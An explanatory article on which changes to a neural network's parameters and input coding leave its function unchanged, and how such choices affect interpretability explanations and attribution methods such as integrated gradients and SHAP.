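# How encoding and parameterization choices affect explanations of neural networks

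## What can be changed in a network without changing what it computes?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets so that the outputs fit the data. Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained network gets from input to output, mostly by inspecting the parameters and the intermediate numbers they produce. But many different parameter settings give exactly the same function, so a claim such as "unit 12 detects edges" might describe what the network computes or only one of many ways to write that computation down. Telling these apart requires knowing which changes to a network leave its function the same. That depends a good deal on the architecture, the fixed plan by which the network's parts connect.

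### Functions and the parameters behind them

In the plainest architecture the network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function σ to every entry:

h = σ(Wx + b)

The entries of Wx + b are the pre-activations of the layer's hidden units, and the entries of h are their activations. The last layer normally leaves out σ. The activation function σ has to be nonlinear, since otherwise all the layers together would be equivalent to a single matrix and bias. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. Transformers, the architecture of today's large language models, add a residual stream, which is a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) that every layer reads from and adds its result to.

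*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) uses the term "realization map" for the map from each parameter setting to the function it computes, and "fiber" for the set of all settings that compute a given function. A function-preserving reparameterization changes the parameters within one fiber, so the output stays the same for every input, once any recoding of the inputs is taken into account. A weaker notion requires only that the loss, the error score that training minimizes, stay the same. In the survey's example, a linear network's loss depends only on inner products between outputs, so rotating all the outputs changes the function but not the loss. The strict notion is the relevant one for explaining what a network computes.

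Here is a network small enough to check by hand, with two bits as inputs:

f(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

The network has two hidden units. When the inputs are bits, the first unit is active only when both inputs are 1, and the second only when x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. The outputs for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 0, −1 and 2.

### Reordering, flipping and rescaling hidden units

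The most obvious way to change a network without changing its function is to reorder the units in a layer. For example, f = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) can also be written f = −ReLU(x1 − x2) + 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). In matrix form, a permutation matrix P reorders the rows of W1 and b1, and its inverse reorders the columns of the next weight matrix, W2. A layer with n units has n! orderings. This works as long as the units share the same activation function.

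Reordering is one case of a general method described by Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. If the pre-activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix A, the next layer can undo the change when some matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. The compensated network then has weights AW1, bias Ab1 and next-layer weights W2B⁻¹. Which matrices A have such a B depends on the activation function. The results below come from that paper, except the one for tanh (an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1), which comes from the survey by Zhao and colleagues.

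| Activation function | Changes A that pass through | Compensating B |
|---|---|---|
| none (identity) | any invertible matrix | A |
| sigmoid | reorderings | A |
| tanh | reorderings and sign flips | A |
| ReLU | reorderings and positive rescalings | A |
| power z^d | reorderings and nonzero rescalings | A with each entry raised to the power d |

The sign flip works for tanh because tanh is odd, meaning tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Negating a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight a leaves its contribution unchanged, since −a·tanh(−z) = a·tanh(z). The sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh, so the flip also works there if a constant is added to the next layer's bias. The flip fails for ReLU. Flipping the second unit of the example turns −ReLU(x1 − x2) into +ReLU(x2 − x1), and on input (1,0) the original term gives −1 while the flipped one gives 0.

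What ReLU does allow is rescaling, since ReLU(λz) = λ·ReLU(z) for any positive λ. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 gives

f = 0.2·ReLU(10x1 + 10x2 − 10) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

On input (1,1), the first unit's activation is now 10 instead of 1, but every output is unchanged. The identity is exact only for activation functions that scale in this way, so it fails for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that many transformers use.

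For tanh networks with one hidden layer, the list in the table is essentially complete. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) builds on Héctor Sussmann's 1992 theorem that, if no unit is redundant, two parameter settings compute the same function only when exchanging and negating units turns one into the other. A unit is redundant if it has zero outgoing weight, has zero incoming weight, or duplicates another unit up to sign. Any of these redundancies lets some parameters vary continuously without changing the function. For instance, two duplicate units can split their total outgoing weight in any proportion.

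ReLU networks are messier. A unit that never switches on can have many different biases without any effect, and no rescaling connects them. Less trivially, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, start from the fact that every layer after the first receives only nonnegative inputs. A unit with nonnegative weights and bias is then never cut off and acts as a linear unit, and linear units can pay for a sign flip elsewhere. The mechanism is the identity ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z). Bits are nonnegative as well, so the example shows it:

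f = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x2 − x1) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2)

This version needs two more units, but the flip requires no extra units in a wider network that already has spare linear ones. Gegenfurtner and colleagues also construct networks in which each pair of consecutive layers allows only the standard changes, while the full network allows others. It is less clear how common these additional changes are in practice. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that if no hidden layer is narrower than the input, a set of parameters of positive measure allows none of them.

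More changes are also possible if the network's output only has to stay the same on some inputs. The two-unit network 3·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1) agrees with f on all four pairs of bits, but at x1 = x2 = ½ it gives −½ where f gives 0, so whether the two are the same function depends on whether fractions are possible inputs.

### Recoding the inputs

None of the changes so far touched the inputs. Suppose the bits arrive in another encoding, related to the old one by x = Ms + t for an invertible matrix M and a fixed vector t. Then

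Wx + b = (WM)s + (b + Wt)

so new weights WM and a new bias b + Wt reproduce every pre-activation exactly. Nothing after the first layer changes, and the activation function plays no part. Centering is the special case that only shifts. Melchior, Fischer and Wiskott (2013), in *How to Center Binary Deep Boltzmann Machines*, prove it for hidden units as well as inputs: if a unit subtracts an offset μ from its inputs, changing μ to μ′ is harmless provided that the bias grows by the weighted sum of μ′ − μ. Their proof covers any activation function and any pattern of connections, including loops.

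For the example, take x = (1 − s)/2, which writes the bit 0 as s = +1 and the bit 1 as s = −1. Starting from the original form of f, without the factor of 10, this gives

f = 2·ReLU(−(s1 + s2)/2) − ReLU((s2 − s1)/2)

and the bias has vanished. It vanishes because the old threshold, 1, happened to equal the average of x1 + x2 over the four inputs. A unit with another threshold would have kept a bias. The outputs match in all four cases:

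| x1, x2 | s1, s2 | First pre-activation | Second pre-activation | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | +1, +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | +1, −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | −1, +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The compensation fails if the first layer has no bias to adjust, or if the recoding is not of the form Ms + t. An image network that pads its borders with zeros must also recode the padding.

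### Rotations, and why ReLU blocks them

A rotation, which here includes reflections, is a change of basis that preserves all lengths and angles. In the table above, the four pairs of pre-activations are the points (−1,0), (0,−1), (0,1) and (1,0). If we rotate them by 90 degrees, sending (z1, z2) to (−z2, z1), and then apply ReLU, the inputs (0,0) and (1,0) both produce the activations (0,0). Since f has to output 0 on one and −1 on the other, no choice of outgoing weights can make the network compute f. Researchers call a basis like this one privileged because the architecture treats it differently from its rotations.

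Godfrey and colleagues transformed one layer of a small image classifier just before its ReLU, froze everything up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 passes through the data. The classifier lost significantly less accuracy after a random reordering with positive rescaling than after a random rotation.

The residual stream of a transformer is different, because no ReLU acts on it directly. A simplified layer does

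x ← x + Wout·σ(Win·RMSNorm(x))

where RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Now replace x by Rx everywhere, for a rotation R. A rotation keeps lengths, so RMSNorm(Rx) = R·RMSNorm(x), as *QuaRot* (2024) puts it in slightly different notation. Replacing Win by WinRᵀ cancels the R, and the hidden units receive exactly the numbers they received before. Replacing Wout by RWout rotates the result to match the stream to which the layer adds it. After the same treatment of the matrices that write the tokens into the stream and read the final answer out of it, the outputs are identical. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this freedom to compress language models.

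Normalization limits which rotations leave the network's computation unchanged. RMSNorm usually comes with gains, learned numbers that multiply each coordinate separately. These do not commute with a rotation, so they have to be multiplied into Win first. LayerNorm, an older alternative, also subtracts the mean of the entries, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this step singles out the all-ones direction. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, therefore allows only rotations with R1 = 1 for LayerNorm models, where 1 is the vector of all ones.

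That restriction applies to LayerNorm as built, but an equivalent rewrite of the network removes it. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives the formula. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the matrix I − (1/D)11ᵀ, where D is the width of the residual stream, and neighboring layers can absorb this matrix along with the gains. This leaves RMSNorm without gains, which commutes with any rotation. All layers must use the same rotation because they all add to the same stream. *SliceGPT* uses a different rotation for each block, but to do so it inserts an extra matrix, absent from the original architecture, into the residual connection.

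### Changes inside attention

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a query Wq·x from the receiving token's vector x, and a key Wk·y from the vector y of each token it might read from. It scores each pair by the inner product (Wq·x)ᵀ(Wk·y), and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values Wv·y with those weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix Wo.

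Only the products WqᵀWk and WoWv matter here. For any invertible matrices A and B, the replacements

Wq → AWq, Wk → (Aᵀ)⁻¹Wk

Wv → BWv, Wo → WoB⁻¹

leave the head's output unchanged. This is much more room than ReLU allows, since A and B may stretch and shear as well as rotate. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, recall a theorem that these changes, together with reordering whole heads, are the only ones for a standard attention layer, as long as the matrices have full rank and no two heads share the same query-key product. Almost all parameter settings satisfy both conditions.

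Most recent language models, though, use rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys, two coordinates at a time, by angles proportional to the token's position. The product of the query and key matrices then becomes WqᵀΘWk, where Θ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens, and A cancels only if it commutes with every such Θ. Tran and colleagues show that A must then consist of separate 2×2 blocks, each of which rotates and scales one pair of coordinates. In a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the free numbers in A from 16,384 to 128. Rotary encodings add no restriction on how the value and output matrices can be changed. The older sinusoidal encodings, which add a position vector to the input, add no restriction on any of the four matrices.

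Grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory, adds a further restriction. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) prove in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that all heads in a group must use the same A and the same B.

A language model's last matrix contains a readout vector for each possible next token. It turns the final state into scores, which a softmax then turns into probabilities. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, point out that adding the same vector to every readout vector shifts all the scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same. Whether this changes the network's output therefore depends on whether "output" means the scores or the probabilities.

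### Three kinds of choice and three effects

All the changes above are exact rewrites, which alter a finished network's parameters without changing the function it computes. Two other kinds of choice are superficially similar.

An analyst can change the coordinates used to describe a network's activations. Write h1 and h2 for the activations of the two hidden units in the example, so that f = 2h1 − h2. With u = (h1 + h2)/√2 and v = (h1 − h2)/√2, the same function is f = (u + 3v)/√2. This change of coordinates is legitimate because the analyst applies it after ReLU and leaves the weights unchanged. Requiring the network to compute u and v as its own hidden activations would be different. *GaugeQuant* (2026) describes this problem in transformers, where one can insert a rotation and its inverse between the activation function and the next matrix, but the weights before the activation function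 cannot fully absorb the rotation.

The other is a convention set before training, such as the encoding of the inputs or the scale and basis of the initial weights. Here, the same formula that is harmless on a finished network can lead to a different network. For example, suppose gradient descent continues after the rescaling by 10. Gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to the slope of the loss, so by the chain rule the first unit's incoming weights now move 100 times more slowly and its outgoing weight 100 times faster, measured in the original units. The two versions compute the same function before the first step but generally different ones after it.

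Which conventions matter depends on the training algorithm. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained copies of a transformer that differed only by a rotation between query and key matrices. Gradient descent kept the copies equivalent. Adam, a standard optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for every coordinate, separated them at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products were 56% apart in relative distance. This happens because Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient, and squaring does not commute with rotation. Reordering coordinates or flipping their signs is still harmless, because squaring commutes with reordering and discards signs. The effect of rotation on performance also varies between networks. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), rotating the parameter space made Adam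 train transformers worse but hardly affected a ResNet-50, an image classifier.

The choice of input encoding can also affect what a network learns. Melchior and colleagues write that restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn a probability distribution over bits, learn to model a set of handwritten digits better than the same digits with every bit flipped. A good model of one set can be rewritten exactly as an equally good model of the other, so the difference cannot be due to capacity.

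A choice of any of these kinds can have up to three effects. First, it can change the explanation. In the original form of the example, the first unit compares a count of ones with a threshold; after recoding, its output depends on the sign of a sum. Second, it can change how much work it takes to find an explanation. Seeing that both pre-activations average to zero over the four inputs takes a small calculation in the original form but no arithmetic in the recoded form. Third, it can change the trained network itself, but only if it is a convention set before training.

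The first effect is easy to mistake for a discovery about the model. Karasan tested a procedure that estimates how many directions in a language model's activations stand out from chance, using shuffled coordinates as the baseline. Exact rewritings of the model changed the estimate in 1,141 of 1,200 cases, even though they preserved its function and the observed spread of its activations. When two separately trained networks have different explanations, the cause is harder to identify, because it may be the description, the computation, or both.

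## How does the coding of the inputs change an explanation?

Recoding a trained network's inputs with x = Ms + t can leave every output the same, but it changes an explanation written in terms of the inputs, because the inputs now mean something else. The change is easiest to see in formulas for functions of bits, where we can count the terms.

### The length of a formula

As before, let s = 1 − 2b, so that 0 becomes +1 and 1 becomes −1. The parity of three bits, meaning whether an odd number of them are 1, is then the single product s1s2s3, which is −1 for an odd number of ones and +1 for an even number. In 0/1 coding the same function is

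(1 − 2b1)(1 − 2b2)(1 − 2b3) = 1 − 2b1 − 2b2 − 2b3 + 4b1b2 + 4b1b3 + 4b2b3 − 8b1b2b3

with eight terms. Every additional bit doubles the number of terms, so n bits need 2^n, which is 1,024 for n = 10.

For AND, which is 1 only if all the bits are 1, it is the other way around. In 0/1 coding it is the product b1b2b3, and in +1/−1 coding it is

(1 − s1 − s2 − s3 + s1s2 + s1s3 + s2s3 − s1s2s3)/8

For ten bits, that is one term against 1,024. Neither coding is simpler for every function.

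In *Exact versus Approximate Representations of Boolean Functions in the De Morgan Basis*, Chattopadhyay, Dahiya and Lovett (2025) contrast the number of terms in a polynomial with its degree, the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term. The degree is the same in both codings. Recoding replaces each variable with a first-degree expression, so it can't raise the degree. It can't lower the degree either, because the reverse recoding would then have to raise it. The number of terms can change, because multiplying out the brackets creates new terms, and whether they cancel depends on the function.

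Even the choice of which input value to call 1 can change how many terms a function needs. As a polynomial in 0/1 bits, the OR of n bits has 2^n − 1 terms. Replacing each bit b with c = 1 − b turns it into 1 − c1c2…cn, which has two. But Chattopadhyay and colleagues construct a function that needs exponentially many terms no matter which bits one replaces this way.

Allowing some error shortens the long formula for AND in +1/−1 coding, but not the one for parity in 0/1 coding. For AND, on the order of n² terms are enough to get within 1/3 of the right value on every input. For parity, a polynomial needs all 2^n terms even if only its sign has to be right, a result by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert that *Polynomials that Sign Represent Parity and Descartes' Rule of Signs* proves in a new way.

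The two formulas for AND also give different impressions of the individual bits, because each bit has a term of its own in +1/−1 coding but not in 0/1 coding. In 0/1 coding, the coefficient of b1 is the effect of switching on the first bit while the others are 0, which for AND is zero. In +1/−1 coding, zero lies halfway between the two values, and the coefficient of s1 is minus half the effect of the first bit averaged over all settings of the others. Both formulas are correct, but they measure a bit's effect from different reference points. Many methods for explaining neural networks also have a reference point, though it's often harder to see.

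### Shifting the inputs of an image classifier

Attribution methods score each input's contribution to a particular output. For images, the scores form a heatmap, and the methods are also called saliency methods. The simplest score is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input.

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested saliency methods by shifting the inputs by a constant. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on handwritten digits (MNIST) with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then made a copy that takes pixel values between −1 and 0, and adjusted its first-layer biases to compensate for the shift, so both networks have 98.3% accuracy. They argued that an attribution method should therefore produce the same heatmap for both networks, a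 requirement they named input invariance.

Gradient times input can fail even on a single linear unit. The unit f = 2x1 − x2 outputs −1 for the input (1, 3). Its gradient is (2, −1), so gradient times input gives the scores (2, −3), which add up to the output. Shifting the inputs by (−1, −1) changes the input to (0, 2), and adding a bias of 1 to compensate keeps the output at 2·0 − 2 + 1 = −1. The gradient is also unchanged, but the scores are now (0, −2). The first input's score has dropped from 2 to 0, and the scores add up to −2, which falls short of the output by the new bias.

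The experiments on MNIST included a uniform shift and shifts by a picture:

| Method | Same heatmap after subtracting 1 from every pixel? | Same heatmap after adding a picture to every image? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | yes | yes |
| Gradient times input | no | no |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | no | no |
| Integrated gradients, black-image baseline | yes | no |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | no | no |
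| PatternAttribution | yes | yes |

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the layers, dividing it among each unit's inputs in proportion to weight times input. PatternAttribution calculates its reference point from the covariance of the data, which a constant shift of the inputs doesn't affect.

The pictures were a checkerboard pattern and a hand-drawn cat. For gradient times input, one can choose any scores and work out the shift that produces them. Shifting the linear unit's inputs by (1.5, −8), to (2.5, −5), makes its scores (5, 5), and setting the bias to −11 keeps the output at −1. Kindermans and colleagues used the same method to make the cat appear in the heatmap, limiting the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit remained visible. People would notice a cat, but they would be much less likely to notice a comparable distortion in audio or text.

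### Baselines

Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), makes the reference point explicit. It compares the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image, and gives input i the score

(xi − xi′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα

The integrated gradients score for input i is the average slope of f with respect to that input along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, multiplied by the change in input i. Averaging helps when the output has leveled off, because the slope at x can be close to zero even if input i had a large effect earlier along the line. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′).

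For the linear unit the slope is constant, so the integrated gradients scores are 2(x1 − x1′) and −(x2 − x2′). With a baseline of (0, 0) they are (2, −3) before the shift and (0, −2) after it, just as for gradient times input. If the baseline shifts with the input, to (−1, −1), the scores stay at (2, −3). Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that integrated gradients scores are preserved in this way under any change in a feature's unit or zero point. For a model that takes a temperature, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that the input, the baseline and the model must all switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius together.

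The zero baseline fails on MNIST because the shift changes what an image of zeros looks like. Before the shift, it is completely black. Afterward, zero is the highest possible pixel value, so it is completely white. The two heatmaps therefore compare the digit with different images, and there is no reason to expect them to agree.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, turn this into a general reply: a baseline is part of the question, so different baselines should give different answers. They trained a small network to estimate the global mean temperature, with natural variability removed, from a map of one year's temperatures. For a simulated map of 2022 the network's output was 15.4°C. They explained this output with integrated gradients and four baselines:

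| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

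These are sensible answers to different questions. The first is why the Earth isn't at 0°C, and the second is what made 2022 warmer than the late nineteenth century.

The reply works well for the last three baselines, because they can be described without mentioning the coding. The average of 1850–1880 is the same climate in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but a map of zeros means a planet at 0°C in one and about −18°C in the other. So anyone who uses a zero baseline by default is asking a question that depends on the coding. As Mamalakis and colleagues note, gradient times input and the usual form of layer-wise relevance propagation always compare with zero, often without the user knowing.

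A zero baseline also causes problems within a single coding. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that it confuses a feature's importance to the model with its difference from zero, and that the path from zero to the input may run through regions where the model had no training data. For bits, *InstaSHAP* (2025) warns that replacing a bit with its baseline value does nothing if the bit already has that value, which can hide interactions. It recommends +1/−1 or one-hot coding to people with less experience of Boolean functions. However, +1/−1 coding helps only if the baseline is a value the bit cannot take, such as zero. If the baseline is still one of the two possible values, the comparison is the same as before.

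There is often no obvious baseline. For weather and climate models, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) lists a long-term average for the day, a reference forecast and another simulation as candidates, and notes that an average state may never occur in reality. A common solution is to average over many baselines, and *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several ways to do this. But averaging is also a choice about which question the explanation answers, and it can change the explanation completely.

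Parity shows this with Shapley values, which are another way to divide f(x) − f(x′) among the inputs. One switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in random order, and records how much each switch changes the output. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all orders. Take the parity of three bits, s1s2s3, for the input 1, 1, 0. With the baseline 0, 0, 0, whichever of the first two bits switches first changes the output from +1 to −1, and the other changes it back, so every bit averages 0. With random fair bits as the baseline, every bit gets 1/3, including the third. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) shows more generally that for a product of d independent inputs that average to zero, every input gets f(x)/d, whatever its value. The scores are the same in either coding of the bits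 if one recodes the baselines too.

Even with a fixed baseline, different methods can give different attributions. For the function (x1 + x2)³, the input (5, 1) and a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and Najmi report that integrated gradients attributes 180 to x1 and 36 to x2, while Shapley values attribute 170 and 46. The climate example doesn't show such differences because its network is close to linear.

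Both methods at least depend only on the function, so exact rewrites of hidden layers cannot affect them. Such rewrites can affect Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values that works layer by layer. For the product x1x2x3, with all inputs 1 and a baseline of 0, Deep SHAP assigns 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 to x1, x2 and x3 if the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if the network multiplies x2 and x3 first.

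### Binned ages and split categories

Analysts often make bigger changes than a shift to data about people before giving the data to a model. They group ages into bins, merge rare categories, or use one-hot coding, which gives each category its own column containing a 1 if the category applies and a 0 otherwise.

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied how the coding of the inputs affects SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values. They used two US census datasets, one for predicting whether a person's income is above $50,000 and one for predicting whether a person has public health insurance. In one group of experiments, they retrained the model for every coding. Binning age changed its rank among the features by up to 20 positions, and where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped three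 to five positions. In the insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race to almost zero.

The other group of experiments kept the model fixed and changed only the inputs to the explanation. For one person in the income data, sorting ages into 12 bins of equal width reduced age's score from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved age from first place to fifth. Hwang and colleagues then searched for bin boundaries that would make age look as unimportant as possible, as a company might do before an audit. The scores still added up to the model's original decision for at least 88% of people, and for at least 98% when the disguised feature was race.

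Unlike the constant shift, binning isn't of the form Ms + t, and it can't be undone because it gives different people the same age. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, works out what this means for KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model. Patel trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict income, froze it, and then binned ages in six different ways. Three bins of equal width, for example, give everybody under 41.3 an age of 29.2. Explaining the frozen model with a binning step in front of it is exactly the same as explaining the model alone for a person with the binned age, compared with other people whose ages are also binned. So the explanation changes at least partly because the model's input describes a different person.

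KernelSHAP relies on random samples, so Patel also measured how much the scores vary between runs of the same explanation. For 120 people, the median change in the score of age was 2.4 to 59 times as large as this noise, depending on the binning. In 45% to 94% of cases, the score changed by more than noise could plausibly explain while the predicted class stayed the same. LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input, was much noisier, and its change exceeded the noise in only two of the six binnings. LIME also sorts every continuous feature into four bins by default, so Patel had to switch this off to get an unbinned case for comparison.

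The order of the features hardly changed, though. The median correlation between the rankings before and after binning was never below 0.979, and in the median case the top three features were the same. Hwang and colleagues found jumps of up to 20 positions, but those are extreme cases, not medians, and they come from retrained models. The income data also have only eight features, so a jump of 20 positions is possible only in a ranking that counts one-hot columns separately, whereas Patel ranked 12 whole features.

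One-hot coding creates an ambiguity of its own. Suppose a model has the columns "smoker" and "non-smoker", exactly one of which is 1. Then these three formulas agree on every real person:

3·smoker

3 − 3·non-smoker

1.5 + 1.5·smoker − 1.5·non-smoker

If half the people in the comparison group smoke, the Shapley values for a smoker are 1.5 and 0 with the first formula, 0 and 1.5 with the second, and 0.75 and 0.75 with the third. The split between the columns is therefore purely a matter of convention, but the sum is always 1.5. This supports adding up the scores of all the columns for race, as Hwang and colleagues do.

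Adding up the columns' attributions is not enough for nonlinear models. SHAP switches columns independently, so it also runs the model on impossible people who are both smokers and non-smokers, or neither. Models that agree on all real people can differ on these inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) avoids this by treating the coding step as part of the model. The explanation then switches the original feature, and the coding step turns each value into a valid set of columns. Patel does the same, and compares each person with 40 real people instead of an average person, because the average of numerical occupation codes would not correspond to any occupation.

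### Codings chosen before training

When Patel trained a second forest on binned ages, the scores changed about twice as much as they did with the frozen forest and a similar number of bins. Both the model and its inputs changed, so this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

The coding of the inputs can determine whether a network learns parity at all. In *Exploiting the equivalence between quantum neural networks and perceptrons*, Mingard, Pointing and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on the parity of n bits, using at most three quarters of the possible inputs and never more than 512. Networks given only the bits did poorly on inputs they had not seen. Mingard and colleagues then added n + 1 inputs, a one-hot code for the number of ones. For the bits 0, 1, 1, these are 0, 0, 1, 0, because the count is two. With these inputs, the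 same kind of network became strongly biased toward parity and learned it.

They did this to show that a suitable coding lets an ordinary network learn parity as well as a quantum model did. The quantum model, whose coding was designed for parity, had learned the function perfectly for seven bits from 64 of the 128 inputs.

The extra inputs help because parity is now the sum of the inputs that stand for odd counts, so a single linear unit could compute it. But the network trained with these inputs is not a rewriting of the one trained on the bits alone. A count in one-hot code is not of the form Ms + t, so no change to the first layer's weights and biases can compensate for it. The two networks also compute different functions, since their outputs differ on inputs that were in neither network's training data.

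The network with the extra inputs does have an exact equivalent that takes only the bits, but this equivalent needs an additional layer. If c is the number of ones, then

ReLU(c − k + 1) − 2·ReLU(c − k) + ReLU(c − k − 1)

is 1 when c = k and 0 for every other whole number, so a layer of ReLU units can produce the one-hot code. Written this way, the network first counts the ones and then checks whether the count is odd. In the version that Mingard and colleagues trained, the coding does the counting before the network receives anything. A correct explanation of that network alone would leave out the harder half of how parity gets computed.

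Networks trained with different codings can still have much in common. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained 56 transformers on the same arithmetic problem, each with the numbers written in a different base, from 2 to 57. The problem, taken from the Collatz sequence, is to find the number reached by starting from an odd number n, replacing n with (3n + 1)/2 until it is even, and then halving it until it is odd again. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 24 and 32. It was higher in even bases, probably because the last digit then shows whether a number is even, and in base 32 it gives the last five binary digits.

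Yet in every base, the models learned the same groups of numbers in the same order. Each group consists of the numbers with a particular binary ending, which determines how many times each of the two steps has to be repeated. The models learned the numbers ending in 001 first, then those ending in 1011. The base-11 model got almost all numbers with these two endings right and almost all others wrong. The base-15 and base-17 models were both right or both wrong on 98% of test inputs. So the base affected how many groups a model learned, but an explanation in terms of binary endings fits all 56 models, including those that never received a number in binary. This does not hold for every task, since when Charton earlier trained transformers to find greatest common divisors, what they learned depended on the base.

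## Why do centered inputs and symmetric activations make average behavior easier to derive?

Changing the encoding can also change how much work it takes to find an explanation. That work is easiest to measure when explaining a single number, such as a network's average output. This number can be estimated by sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, tries to derive it from the weights instead.

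In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation is a formal description of a network's structure that an algorithm uses to estimate the network's average output. It can be as long as the network and just as hard for people to read. Suppose a network outputs 1 when three independent conditions all hold and 0 otherwise, and each condition holds for one input in a million. An algorithm given this structure can multiply the three probabilities to get an average output of 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single 1.

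The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate mechanistic if the algorithm deduces it from the network's structure. The term has no formal definition, but an example illustrates it. Suppose an algorithm starts with an explanation suggesting that the average output of a network with n input bits is 0, then tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic method would estimate 100/2ⁿ, because the explanation gives no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like these hundred. The conjecture behind this work, which *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the "matching sampling principle", is that for any architecture some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling.

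### When the average is zero by symmetry

One class of networks has an explanation that fits in two lines. Take a network with an odd activation function φ, such as tanh, and no biases. Suppose also that the inputs are symmetric about zero, so that x and −x are equally likely. Every step of the network then passes on a change of sign:

W(−x) = −Wx and φ(−z) = −φ(z)

Therefore f(−x) = −f(x) for the whole network, and the outputs for x and −x cancel. Writing E for the average over the inputs,

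E[f(x)] = E[f(−x)] = −E[f(x)]

so the average is exactly 0, as long as it exists. The proof works for any weights, width and depth, and it needs no arithmetic. Sampling would only get close to 0, and it would give no reason to expect exactly 0.

The same proof applies to each hidden unit and to the product of any odd number of activations in a layer. Finding the variance of the output still takes work, because the proof does not cover products of an even number of activations.

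All three conditions matter. If s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, tanh(s) averages 0, but adding a bias of 1 gives tanh(2) = 0.964 and tanh(0) = 0, which average 0.482. If the input x is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, tanh(x) averages 0.381 even without a bias.

The remaining condition is the odd activation function, and ReLU doesn't meet it. Suppose that the input z follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. ReLU(z) then averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. If the mean of z is μ instead of 0, the average is

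μΦ(μ) + p(μ)

where p(μ) is the height of the standard bell curve at μ and Φ(μ) is the area under it to the left of μ. For μ = 0.5 this is 0.5 × 0.691 + 0.352, or about 0.698.

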